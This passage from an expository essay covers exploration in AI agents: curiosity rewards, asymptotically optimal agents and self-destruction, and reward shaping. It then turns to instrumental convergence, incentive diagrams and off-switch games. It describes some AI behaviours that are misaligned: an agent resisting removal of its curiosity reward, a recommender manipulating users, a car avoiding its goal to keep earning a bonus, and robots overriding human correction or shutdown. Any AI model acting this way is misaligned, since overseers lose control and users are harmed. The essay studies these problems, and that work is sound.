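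Information gain worked best for finding a prize that was there from the start, while novelty worked best for finding one that appeared later without warning. Gruaz and colleagues also tested an equal mixture of the two in 135 further types of world, and in nearly all of them it came close to the best result on all three measures of exploration.

This complicates the human evidence, because the maze that Xu and colleagues used resembles the long corridor, where novelty-seeking does well. Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment in a branching maze, where people might seek information. For machines, the results suggest that a designer who copied one human drive could easily copy the wrong one. They don't show that a planner needs any such drive, because the only agent in the comparison without a curiosity reward acted at random.

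### From evolved minds to built ones

The experiments make it likely that people both value some information for its own sake and plan some of their exploration. This doesn't establish that a machine with general intelligence would need both. People also needed childhoods and hands to become what they are, but that doesn't mean a machine must have them. The experiments would imply that machines need curiosity only if curiosity was necessary for human intelligence and machines face the difficulty that made it necessary.

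Some evidence suggests that curiosity contributes to what people achieve. Lau and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which intellectual curiosity predicted academic performance even after accounting for intelligence. But this is a correlation among people who all have some curiosity and mostly go to school. Nobody has been able to compare them with people who plan well but have no curiosity, so the human evidence cannot show what planning would achieve without curiosity.

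Singh and colleagues argue that evolution selects whatever inner rewards suit a particular kind of learner. If so, the reasons curiosity evolved apply to some machines more than others. A machine that learns by trial and error faces much the same difficulty that Nagel emphasises, learning from long-delayed rewards, but this difficulty is much smaller for a machine that starts with a large body of human knowledge.

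Octopuses and people are both curious, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain, so curiosity may well have evolved more than once. This suggests that curiosity is useful to many different kinds of learners. But it is not enough for general intelligence, since rats and octopuses are curious without being generally intelligent.

Human adults are harder to reconcile with the view that curiosity is needed only early in learning. The participants in the picture maze were 24 years old on average and knew a great deal about the world, yet novelty still attracted them. Byrnes can reply that he claims only that designers could switch the drive off, not that evolution did. But evolution can make a drive weaken with age, as the drive to play does in many animals. Curiosity may survive in adults because it still helps people who plan as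 imperfectly as Xu and colleagues found, or only because it has done too little harm for evolution to remove it.

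## How long each kind of agent keeps exploring

The design of an artificial agent largely determines how long it will explore if nobody intervenes. A Bayes-optimal planner stops exploring once it expects more reward from using what it already knows than from learning more. Theorists have also designed agents that never stop exploring entirely, and have proved results about the benefits and risks of this design.

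Most of this theory concerns an agent with a single life in a world that never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy $\pi$ in a world $\mu$ after a history $h$ is a weighted average of the rewards to come:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma_k$ is the weight the agent gives it. A value of 1 means the full reward at every step forever. An agent is asymptotically optimal over a class of worlds if, in every one of them, its value approaches the best value available from its current position:

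$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\to 0$$

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions of this guarantee. In the strong version, the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1, while in the weak version only its average over the agent's life has to. Both compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that falls into a pit it can't leave is optimal from then on, because nothing else it could do there would be better.

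### Settling for good enough

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the purest example of a planner. It is Bayes-optimal, and its prior covers every world that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on worlds that have shorter programs. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what planning would achieve with unlimited computation. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal even in the weak sense, contrary to Hutter's conjecture.

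*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the proof using a simple world. At home, the agent can stay for a reward of 1/2 or leave to explore. If it leaves at step $t$, it enters a corridor long enough to reduce the agent's value to at most $1/t$. With a discount factor of 0.95, a trip starting at step 100 lasts 90 steps, and one starting at step 10,000 lasts 180.

AIXI eventually stops making these trips and stays at home for good. The true world is deterministic and always matches what the agent observes, so the agent never gives it less than its prior probability, $w$. Staying at home in that world is worth 1/2, so the agent can always expect at least $w/2$ from its best plan. The true value of a trip falls towards zero, so it eventually drops below this level. If $w$ is 1 per cent, the level is 0.005, and any trip after step 200 is worth less. From then on, the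 agent would leave only if it overrated the trip. It can't keep doing that forever, because a Bayesian agent eventually learns what its own policy yields.

A second world could be identical until the agent has stopped exploring, after which leaving home would bring the full reward of 1. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so in the second it also stays at home forever, for a reward of 1/2. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

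Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with numbers. One button always gives 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it may never start paying. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and gives a start at step $i$ a probability of $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$. Its discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, there is a one in four chance that the second button already pays, so trying it once and keeping to it only if it pays is worth

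$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5\approx 0.59$$

against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the button will never pay. Even on the most favourable assumptions, another try is then worth only 0.46, however long the agent waits. The same arithmetic rules out further tries after any failure later than step 8. If the button starts paying at step 1,000, an agent that last tried it at step 10 will miss half the available reward for the rest of its life.

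Stopping is optimal under this agent's prior. After a failure at step 10, it is 92 per cent sure that the button will never pay, so another try is worth less than its other options. A different prior would keep it exploring. If the agent believed that the button had a 1 per cent chance of starting to pay at each step, then ten steps after a failure the chance that it had started would be 9.6 per cent. That is enough to justify another try, and the agent would go on checking until the button paid. Orseau's proof shows only that every planner of this kind fails in some world, and such a planner may keep exploring in others. According to Leike, a Bayes-optimal planner is asymptotically optimal in a finite world where it can always get back to any state, provided it knows this about the world and becomes more patient as it ages.

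A bad prior can do much more damage, and may keep an agent from ever exploring. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They choose any policy the agent could follow and put most of the prior's weight on worlds where departing from that policy brings a reward of zero forever. These worlds look just like ordinary ones as long as the agent follows the policy, so nothing it observes counts against them. In one of Leike's examples, an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits gets only every third bit right and never tries anything else, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

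Aslanides (2017) notes in *AIXIjs* that in passive learning, enough data will eventually overcome a bad prior. An agent that chooses its own data, however, can avoid the data that would correct its prior. Adding an exploration method to AIXI can alleviate this problem, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

### Agents that never quite stop

An agent can't be asymptotically optimal in every computable world unless it explores infinitely often, because the world might change just after it stops exploring. Each bout of exploring has to last about as many steps as the agent looks ahead, since the reward may lie at the end of a long path. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, rewards 59 or more steps away make up less than 5 per cent of the total weight, so a 59-step bout would cover nearly all of it.

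The agent must also explore more and more rarely, or it will give up too much reward. One way to do both is to explore with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. That produces about 7 explorations in the first thousand steps and 14 in the first million, and the number grows without limit. But Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring at random, regardless of the situation, can miss things that are visible only at rare moments. If a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, this agent will explore at only one of those moments on average, however long it runs.

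At each step, BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, calculates how much information it can expect from the most informative plan available. If the amount is above a threshold, it follows that plan for its full planning horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal plan and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small remaining uncertainties. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal as long as its horizon grows slowly enough compared with its age.

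Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved the strong version with an agent called Inq, short for "inquisitive". Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, each planned to yield as much information as possible. At each step, its chance of taking the next action of an $m$-step expedition is

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\text{IG}}\right\}$$

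where $V^{\text{IG}}$ is the information the expedition is expected to yield and $\eta$ is a constant. The chance is at most 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/36 for each step of a three-step expedition. Inq never commits itself in advance, so it has to decide at random to continue at every step, and it completes a given three-step expedition at most once in 46,656 attempts.

The strong guarantee requires something like this, even though it seems wasteful. Whenever an agent commits to a long period of exploring, its value drops well below the best available. A deterministic agent can avoid these drops only by giving up exploring, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds. Inq's value stays close to the best because at any given moment Inq probably won't explore. Its guarantee also requires that it doesn't become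 ever more far-sighted with age.

Both agents explore less over time because they have a limited amount to learn. A prior with finite entropy contains a finite amount of uncertainty, and the information an agent can expect to gain in its whole life can't exceed that amount:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{information gain}_t\Big]\le H(\text{prior})$$

An agent that begins with 1,024 equally likely worlds has 10 bits of uncertainty, so on average it can have at most 100 separate bouts of exploring with an expected gain of a tenth of a bit each. The average in one particular world could be up to 1,024 times as high, but it is still finite. If Inq's chance of exploring stayed above some fixed level, it would eventually gain more information than the entropy of its prior, which is impossible. This argument requires that entropy to be finite, so Cohen and colleagues give complicated worlds slightly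 less weight than AIXI does. An agent rewarded for surprise has no such limit on its exploring in a noisy world, such as one with a noisy television.

In Cohen and colleagues' tests on grids with a single source of reward, Inq did about as well as BayesExp. On the larger grid, both did better than Thompson sampling. When the Thompson sampling agent sampled a world whose reward was too far away for its planner to reach, it moved at random instead of looking in new places.

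Persistent exploration can also put Thompson sampling at a disadvantage for a long time. Leike proved that it is asymptotically optimal in a sense that allows occasional bad choices as long as they become ever less likely. He then gives it a row of levers. One always yields slightly less than 1, exactly one of the others yields 1, and the rest yield nothing. Suppose there are 100 others and the safe lever yields 0.99. Over 100 pulls, a Bayes-optimal planner that is impatient enough to stay with the safe lever loses a total of 1 compared with an agent that knew the best lever. Thompson sampling loses about 50 because it tries lever after lever. It overtakes the planner only after about 5,000 pulls, when the planner's losses have also reached about 50.

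### Counting only what matters for reward

BayesExp and Inq investigate anything that would change their beliefs, whether or not it would help them earn reward. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, proposes a measure that takes reward into account:

$$\text{EP}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\Big|V^{*}_{\nu}-\hat V^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}\Big|$$

For each world $\nu$ that the agent still considers possible, the formula takes the policy that would be best there, $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$, and finds the difference between what that policy would earn in $\nu$ and the agent's current estimate, $\hat V$. It then averages these differences, weighted by the agent's posterior, $w$. If the exploration potential is zero, the agent correctly values every policy that might be the best.

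Leike's example has three levers with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. An agent that seeks information keeps pulling the third lever even after it is clearly a bad choice, because it is as informative as the others. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the two levers that might be best.

In the earlier example with levers A and B, the exploration potential, unlike the information gain, depends on what A pays. It is 0.12 if A pays 0.6 and only 0.045 if A pays 0.9. This makes it closer to the value of information, but it still leaves out the reward an agent gives up to learn. If A pays 0.9, a planner with only a few pulls left would ignore B, whereas an agent that had to reduce its exploration potential to zero would eventually try it.

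Leike proved that an agent becomes asymptotically optimal if it reduces its exploration potential to zero and gradually switches to exploiting what it knows. Conversely, any asymptotically optimal agent must reduce its exploration potential to zero, provided that each possible world has one clearly best policy. In a test with four levers, an agent that always tried to reduce its exploration potential did better than a standard optimistic method after 10,000 pulls but worse than Thompson sampling. Leike warns that this strategy is generally not a good way to earn reward in more complex worlds.

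### Trying everything

An asymptotically optimal agent can make any number of early mistakes, but it has to try everything, and some of what it tries may be fatal. Cohen and colleagues made this precise in a 2020 theorem that needs two definitions and an assumption.

- An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and some computable plan would bring about the event within a fixed number of steps from that situation, with at least a fixed probability above zero. "Recognisable" means that a computer program could tell when the situation has occurred.
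- An event becomes inaccessible if it is not accessible infinitely often. After some point, the agent no longer keeps getting recognisable chances to cause it.
- The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value in the true world never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

The theorem then holds for every event:

> If the true world satisfies the No Heaven assumption and an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, then with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

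If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing, but a person or robot in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before they could no longer do anything dangerous. The theorem also applies to any other disaster that the agent keeps having opportunities to cause. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, covering events that they could cause from situations that take up a lasting share of their time.

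The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often. Suppose it tries some one-step plan only five times, although the situation that calls for it keeps recurring. Imagine another world that is exactly like the true one, except that a sixth try would bring the full reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth try, so its experience is the same in both worlds. In the imagined world, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for a value that stays clearly below 1, because by assumption the true world contains no heaven. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which is a contradiction because the imagined world is computable and so the agent's guarantee covers it. The same argument extends to longer plans, one step at a time.

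If a plan has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing the event each time it is tried, the chance that the event hasn't happened after $N$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For example, if an action has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 tries, and this chance approaches zero as the tries continue.

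Theorists had already seen the danger. Leike observed in his thesis, in wording he credits to Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. In their earlier paper on Inq, Cohen and colleagues noted that an agent that destroys itself on its first step meets the definition of asymptotic optimality, because it earns nothing afterwards whatever it does. One of the researchers who proved the 2020 theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and was bothered that he might be missing out on a great deal.

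### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an alternative agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor instead of choosing its own experiments. The mentor might be a person or an existing system that Mentee's designers trust. Most of the time Mentee follows the plan with the highest expected reward, but it sometimes hands control to the mentor. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about the world and about how the mentor behaves. Like Inq's exploring, these handovers become rarer over time because the agent's priors have finite entropy.

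Mentee's guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as its mentor's, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may surpass it.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Mentee's mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The asymptotically optimal agents kept exploring until they fell into traps.

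An earlier design by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a human mentor in a similar way, but for whole episodes at a time. They point out that the operators could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the agent's performance. The operators would then lose the guarantee that the agent would keep improving.

Leaving exploration to a mentor makes only the exploration safe. Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen. It also needs a mentor who can be trusted with the task, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. A mentor may avoid some dangerous actions only because they are too complicated or unfamiliar to have come up, and Mentee might still favour them.

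### Prior knowledge and safety

The theorem applies only to agents whose guarantee covers every computable world, including absurd ones where a sixth try leads to heaven. An agent that rules out such worlds doesn't have to test them. If acid destroys a robot in every world it considers possible, the robot has nothing to learn from a bath of acid. The agents trained with curiosity rewards in Minecraft and Atari games have no such guarantee, so the theorem does not imply that they will try everything.

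Near-certainty that acid is harmful only delays the danger. If the robot thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that acid is harmless, settling the question would give it about 0.00002 bits of information on average. A BayesExp robot with a threshold of $1/\sqrt{t}$ bits at step $t$, and nothing else to learn, will therefore bathe in acid after about two billion steps. That may be longer than anyone would run it, and the theorem gives no time limit. But the robot makes this decision without considering what it might gain from the bath besides information.

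A Bayes-optimal planner with the same doubt would compare the bath with what it already has. Even if harmless acid led straight to heaven, the bath's expected value would be only a millionth of the maximum. The planner would refuse as long as it expected more than that from carrying on as before, no matter how long it lived. Its reluctance to explore, which can make it settle for less than the best, keeps it alive in this case. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges that the risk is no longer worthwhile.

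But a Bayes-optimal planner is not safe in general, because it will run a dangerous experiment whenever the expected gain is large enough. The caterpillar in the earlier example could expect 420 from staying on its weed and 600 from visiting the bush. If a bird might eat it on the way and end its rewards, the trip would still be the better choice as long as the chance of that was below about 30 per cent. The caterpillar counts its death only as a loss of future meals, and a planner whose reward function left out harm to others would not count that harm at all.

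The planner's choice is also only as good as its prior. Leike describes two worlds in which one action leads to full reward forever and the other to no reward forever, with the actions swapped between the worlds. No agent can do well in both. A planner that thought one world slightly more likely would choose at once and might lose all future reward on its first step, without having explored in the usual sense. A dogmatic prior can cause the opposite mistake and keep a planner from investigating something harmless.

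Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to childhood. For years, parents try to arrange their children's surroundings so that mistakes are not permanent. A child may break an arm but not a neck, and is supposed to learn enough to judge later which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A curiosity reward could work similarly if designers used it only early in training, for example in a simulator. The agent could try nearly everything while its mistakes were reversible, then rely on planning in the real world, when mistakes could be permanent. It would still need accurate beliefs about dangers the simulator left out.

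## Which kind of exploration is easier to limit

If an agent explores because of a curiosity reward, a developer may be able to reduce its exploration by changing a single number. A planner that explores because information serves its goals has no equivalent setting, since its exploration depends on how much it values future rewards, what it believes and what its goal is. Changing any of these to reduce exploration usually affects its other decisions too.

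### Turning down a curiosity reward

The developer of a curious agent can lower the weight on its curiosity reward over time or set it to zero, as Byrnes proposes doing once an agent knows enough. Because this reward is separate from the task reward, the developer can also record each one and notice if the curiosity reward starts to dominate.

The weight on a curiosity bonus is easy to find in an agent's design, but it is hard to choose the right value. Lidayan and colleagues built a world of eight places in a row, with a reward at the far end and, near the start, a television that switched at random between two pictures. They gave a simple learner a bonus for prediction errors. When the bonus had a weight of 4 or more, the learner reliably ended up watching the television and earned almost none of the real reward.

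A bonus weight that is safe in one world may be far too high in another. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned their bonuses separately for each of five small maps, and chose a weight of 0.1 for the prediction-error bonus on one map and 0.000001 on another. They also compared how much time agents spent on each square with and without a bonus, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical patterns to 2 for patterns with no overlap. The averages on four of the maps ranged from 0.27 to 0.99. Any two training runs would differ somewhat, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the bonuses. Still, it seems that a bonus can change how an agent does a task without changing its score much.

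If a developer removes the reward for curiosity, an agent that learned by trial and error may keep exploring out of habit. A planner that works out each plan from its current reward function will change its behaviour at once, but it will still explore when that helps with its task. An agent that values learning for its own sake has a reason to keep its curiosity, so it may try to prevent the change if it understands that the change is coming.

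### A bonus that cancels out

Developers can also design a bonus so that nobody has to remove it later, by using the form that Lidayan and colleagues proved safe for a perfect learner, $\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$, where the score $\phi$ depends on the agent's history. The technique, potential-based shaping, works because the payments cancel. Writing $\phi_t$ for the score at step $t$, their discounted total is

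$$(\gamma\phi_1-\phi_0)+\gamma(\gamma\phi_2-\phi_1)+\gamma^2(\gamma\phi_3-\phi_2)+\dots=-\phi_0.$$

Every score after $\phi_0$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these scores cancel and only $\phi_0$ remains. The agent can't affect $\phi_0$ because it describes the agent before its first action.

Suppose the score is the number of different levers an agent has tried, and the discount factor is 0.9. Trying a new lever raises the score by 1 and earns a bonus of 0.9. The higher score reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 at every later step, and those reductions total exactly 0.9 when discounted back to the step when the agent tried the lever. The bonus therefore arrives early enough to encourage a learner that needs quick feedback, but adds nothing to the agent's total discounted reward over its lifetime.

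An agent that looks only $k$ steps ahead includes only part of the sum, so a leftover of $\gamma^k\phi_k$ can still influence it. At a discount factor of 0.95, the leftover is 36 per cent of the score after 20 steps and 0.6 per cent after 100. A short-sighted planner might therefore still seek the bonus.

The proof that no other form is always safe is also simple. Suppose the added reward at some step differs from this form by $\Delta$. Lidayan and colleagues construct a world in which the better of two actions is ahead by only $\Delta/2$, so the added reward makes the agent choose the worse one.

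They tested the theorem in their experiment with two levers and ten pulls, where untrained learners explored too much. One lever gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The score behind the bonus was the number of times the learner had pulled whichever lever first produced a reward. Only the process that trained the learners received the bonus.

The cancelling form of this bonus helped learners settle on a lever sooner, and they still reached the best strategy. When the researchers instead added the same score as an ordinary reward, learners stayed with the first lever that produced a reward, even if it was the bad one. If learners choose their first lever at random, they get a reward from the bad lever on that pull in one task in twenty. Staying with it for the other nine pulls gives up 7.2 rewards on average.

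Another theorem covers ordinary training, in which an agent learns to act in a single world. It requires a score that never falls and cannot exceed some limit. For example, if the score starts at 0 and cannot exceed 100, it can rise by 1 or more at most 100 times. After the last such rise, the bonus differs by less than 1 between any two ways of acting, so the behaviour that looks best with the bonus is within 1 of the best without it. The same holds for any smaller margin, although the agent may take longer to reach it. All episodes must be the same length, or the developer must give the agent the rest of the bonus when an episode ends early.

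Lidayan and colleagues illustrated this with 100 levers, one of which always gave a reward of 10. A model-free agent with a cancelling bonus for each new lever tried more levers than an agent that relied on random pulls, and it still learned to pull the right lever at every step. Other agents received a bonus for varying their last ten pulls. If this bonus is calculated with natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers would earn up to 23 per step, more than twice the reward from the right lever. These agents kept alternating between the right lever and others.

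In *Mountain Car*, a standard test, a car has to leave a valley but is too weak to drive straight up. It must first climb the opposite slope to build momentum, and it receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. The researchers compared three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom:

- When they paid the current distance as an ordinary reward, the car climbed further early in training but later avoided the goal. Reaching it would have ended the payments.
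- When they used the current distance as the score in the cancelling form, the car did not learn faster, possibly because it lost the bonus each time it rolled back.
- When they used the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not avoid it.

The greatest distance is a better measure of what the agent has learned, because rolling downhill does not erase what the agent discovered about how to climb. This measure also meets the theorem's conditions, since it never decreases and the width of the valley limits it.

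The same method fixed the learner that watched television. The researchers replaced its prediction-error bonus with two cancelling bonuses, one for being in unfamiliar places and one for improving its predictions on a fixed set of examples. The learner then did not get stuck at the television, and it found the real reward faster than a learner without a bonus.

These results make a curiosity reward much safer to leave on, because its size no longer determines what a successful learner ends up doing. But they don't limit what the agent does while it is still learning, and someone has to choose a suitable score by hand. The bonus is also designed not to change exploration done for the task itself.

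### What would keep the caterpillar at home

The caterpillar that left its weed to check a nearby bush had no curiosity reward to remove. The weed was worth 21 per meal, and the bush had a one in ten chance of being worth 150 per meal. With a cost of 5 per crossing and a discount factor of 0.95, the trip was worth 600 and staying was worth 420.

To see what would keep it at home, let $p$ be the chance that the bush has food and $C$ a one-off charge for the trip. The gain from going is

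$$-5-C+\gamma\left[\frac{150p}{1-\gamma}+(1-p)\left(-5\gamma+\frac{21\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\right)\right]-\frac{21}{1-\gamma}.$$

The terms in square brackets are the value of finding food and staying, and the value of finding none and returning. The last term is the value of never leaving. Exploration stops when the whole expression falls below zero.

If the developer changes only the discount factor, this happens below about 0.815. But lowering it makes the caterpillar less patient about everything. At 0.95, a reward ten steps away keeps 60 per cent of its value, but at 0.81 it keeps only 12 per cent. An agent this impatient would also neglect repairs, or warnings about problems that are still some way off. It might also explore anyway if the possible reward were larger. If the bush might give 300 per meal, the discount factor would have to fall below about 0.63 to keep the caterpillar at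 home.

If only the chance of food changes, the caterpillar stops exploring when that chance falls below the earlier threshold of about 2.8 per cent. The developer could remove food from most bushes, which would leave caterpillars with less to eat. The developer could instead train the caterpillar to believe that food is rarer than it is, but that false belief would affect every other decision that depends on it.

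The belief might not last, either. Suppose the caterpillar starts out thinking there is a 2 per cent chance that a bush has food, then notices a scent that is twice as likely when food is there. Its estimate rises to 3.9 per cent, which is enough for it to go to the bush. If the wind blew it onto the bush, it would try a bite at any chance above about 0.75 per cent, because it would already be there.

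A one-off charge stops the exploratory trip if it exceeds 180. This is a more precise control, because a charge of 181 would not stop a caterpillar that already knew the bush had food and would gain 2,425 by moving there. However, that charge stops working if the weed begins to fail. If the weed gave only 5 per meal, exploring would be worth 253 more than staying, and the caterpillar would make the trip despite the charge.

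The charge also doesn't apply to other sources of information, and penalizing one source can make another more attractive. Suppose another caterpillar has visited the bush and can report at once what is there. Hearing the report before planning would add about 62 to the value of the best plan without the charge and about 224 with it, because the charge would stop the first caterpillar from going to look for itself.

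A developer could also cap the goal. If the caterpillar counted every meal above 55 as 55, the trip would no longer be worthwhile. But the caterpillar would then have no reason to choose a plant giving 150 over one giving 60, even with both in front of it.

Designers can make fewer such changes to agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. They can limit exploration only by giving up the guarantee, for instance by leaving exploration to a mentor.

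### Information is useful for most goals

A planner given a different goal will often investigate different things but still seek information. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for a very wide range of goals. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists information among the commonly proposed examples, along with survival, resources and keeping one's options open. It describes information as a way for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals.

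Tarsney represents a goal as a set of values for possible outcomes and asks what an agent would do if those values were random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Suppose such an agent must choose one of two doors. The outcome behind each door depends on whether a covered coin shows heads or tails, so there are four possible outcomes. By Good's theorem, the agent never expects to do worse by taking a free look at the coin before choosing, whatever its goal.

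Looking at the coin helps if the best door after heads differs from the best door after tails. This is true of half of all random goals with two doors, and nine in ten with ten doors. Fewer agents will look if they have to give up some value to do so. With two doors and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about a fifth of random goals justify giving up 0.1 to look.

How much an agent would give up for information matters because claims about convergence are easily overstated. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that many agents pursue certain things from the claim that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people sometimes pursue money, but few want to rule the world. Similarly, most planners want some information, but that doesn't mean they would do anything to get it.

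Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. A developer may be able to use convergence to predict that an agent will want to learn something, but may need to know the agent's goal to predict whether it prefers a map or a weather report. A developer who knows the goal can often make better predictions by asking which facts would help the agent achieve it.

### Testing which facts an agent wants

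Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a test for this. The developer draws a diagram with the agent's decision, its reward and the relevant facts, and adds arrows showing what affects what. An arrow into the decision means that the agent can see that fact before choosing. To test a fact $X$ that the decision does not affect, the developer adds an arrow from it to the decision and checks whether

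$$X \perp U^D \mid \text{(other observations and the decision)}.$$

Here $U^D$ is the part of the reward that the decision can affect. The formula means that once the other observations and the decision are known, no path in the diagram lets $X$ give more information about $U^D$. A known variable blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain or is a common cause. A common effect also blocks the path, unless that effect or something it influences is known.

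Knowing $X$ has no value to the agent if every path is blocked, whatever numbers the developer puts into the diagram. If a path is open, knowing $X$ is valuable for at least some numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that no test based on the diagram alone can rule out value in more cases.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a fitness tracker that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The tracker records the user's step count but not their physical activity. Knowing the activity would help, because it determines how much the user should eat, but an estimate of walking distance would not, because the tracker calculates it entirely from the step count.

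Everitt and colleagues also describe a system that predicts students' university grades, where race affects which high school a student attends and the school affects the grade. If the system is given the school, it gains nothing from learning the student's race. If the designers hide the school so that predictions no longer depend on race, race becomes useful to the system. The change then works only as long as the system can't learn students' race another way. Similarly, the charge stopped the caterpillar from exploring only until it could ask someone else.

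A developer can also change the reward so that a fact no longer matters to the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it a reason to manipulate users' opinions. To remove that reason, they propose rewarding it for the clicks a separate model predicts. If the system can already see that model's predictions, it also has no reason to learn more about the users, because nothing it learned could raise its reward. But it would then have no reason to correct the model's mistakes about what users like.

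The diagram shows whether a fact could be worth knowing, but not how much it is worth. In the example with two levers, the unknown lever's chance of paying has an open path to the reward whether the known lever pays 0.6 or 0.9, even though a single trial is worth nothing at 0.9. The method also requires the developer to know what affects what, and there may be no accurate diagram yet for an agent exploring unfamiliar surroundings. It has trouble with relationships that change over time and covers only one decision at a time, although a developer can treat an agent's whole plan as a single decision.

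### An agent that is unsure what people want

A developer may sometimes want an agent to seek information. An agent that tries to do what people want, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to ask them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows that such an agent may also have a reason to let people switch it off.

In their game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the robot off. If $U$ is what the action is worth to the person, and the person always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting is

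$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

As in Good's theorem, this gain is never negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely for the booking's worth to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, she has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

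The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that Alice wants the hotel. If it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If it is certain, asking adds nothing.

The confident robot also stops benefiting from asking if Alice makes even a few mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, asking and obeying is worth $40.5-41\varepsilon$, so the robot does better to book without asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The less confident robot, for which asking was worth 18, should keep asking and obeying until $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 31 per cent.

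A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a large off switch. But the robot's judgement depends on its prior, and a robot that is confident for bad reasons will ignore good advice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

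Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. If a robot meets the conditions of Good's theorem and can decide for itself after hearing Alice's answer, it never expects to do worse by listening. But if it thinks she answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time, the confident robot will book the hotel even if she says no. So wanting information about people is not enough to make an agent obey them.

The robot may also have information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with a program for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the program suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer has. The results of running the program are:

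| Computer | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

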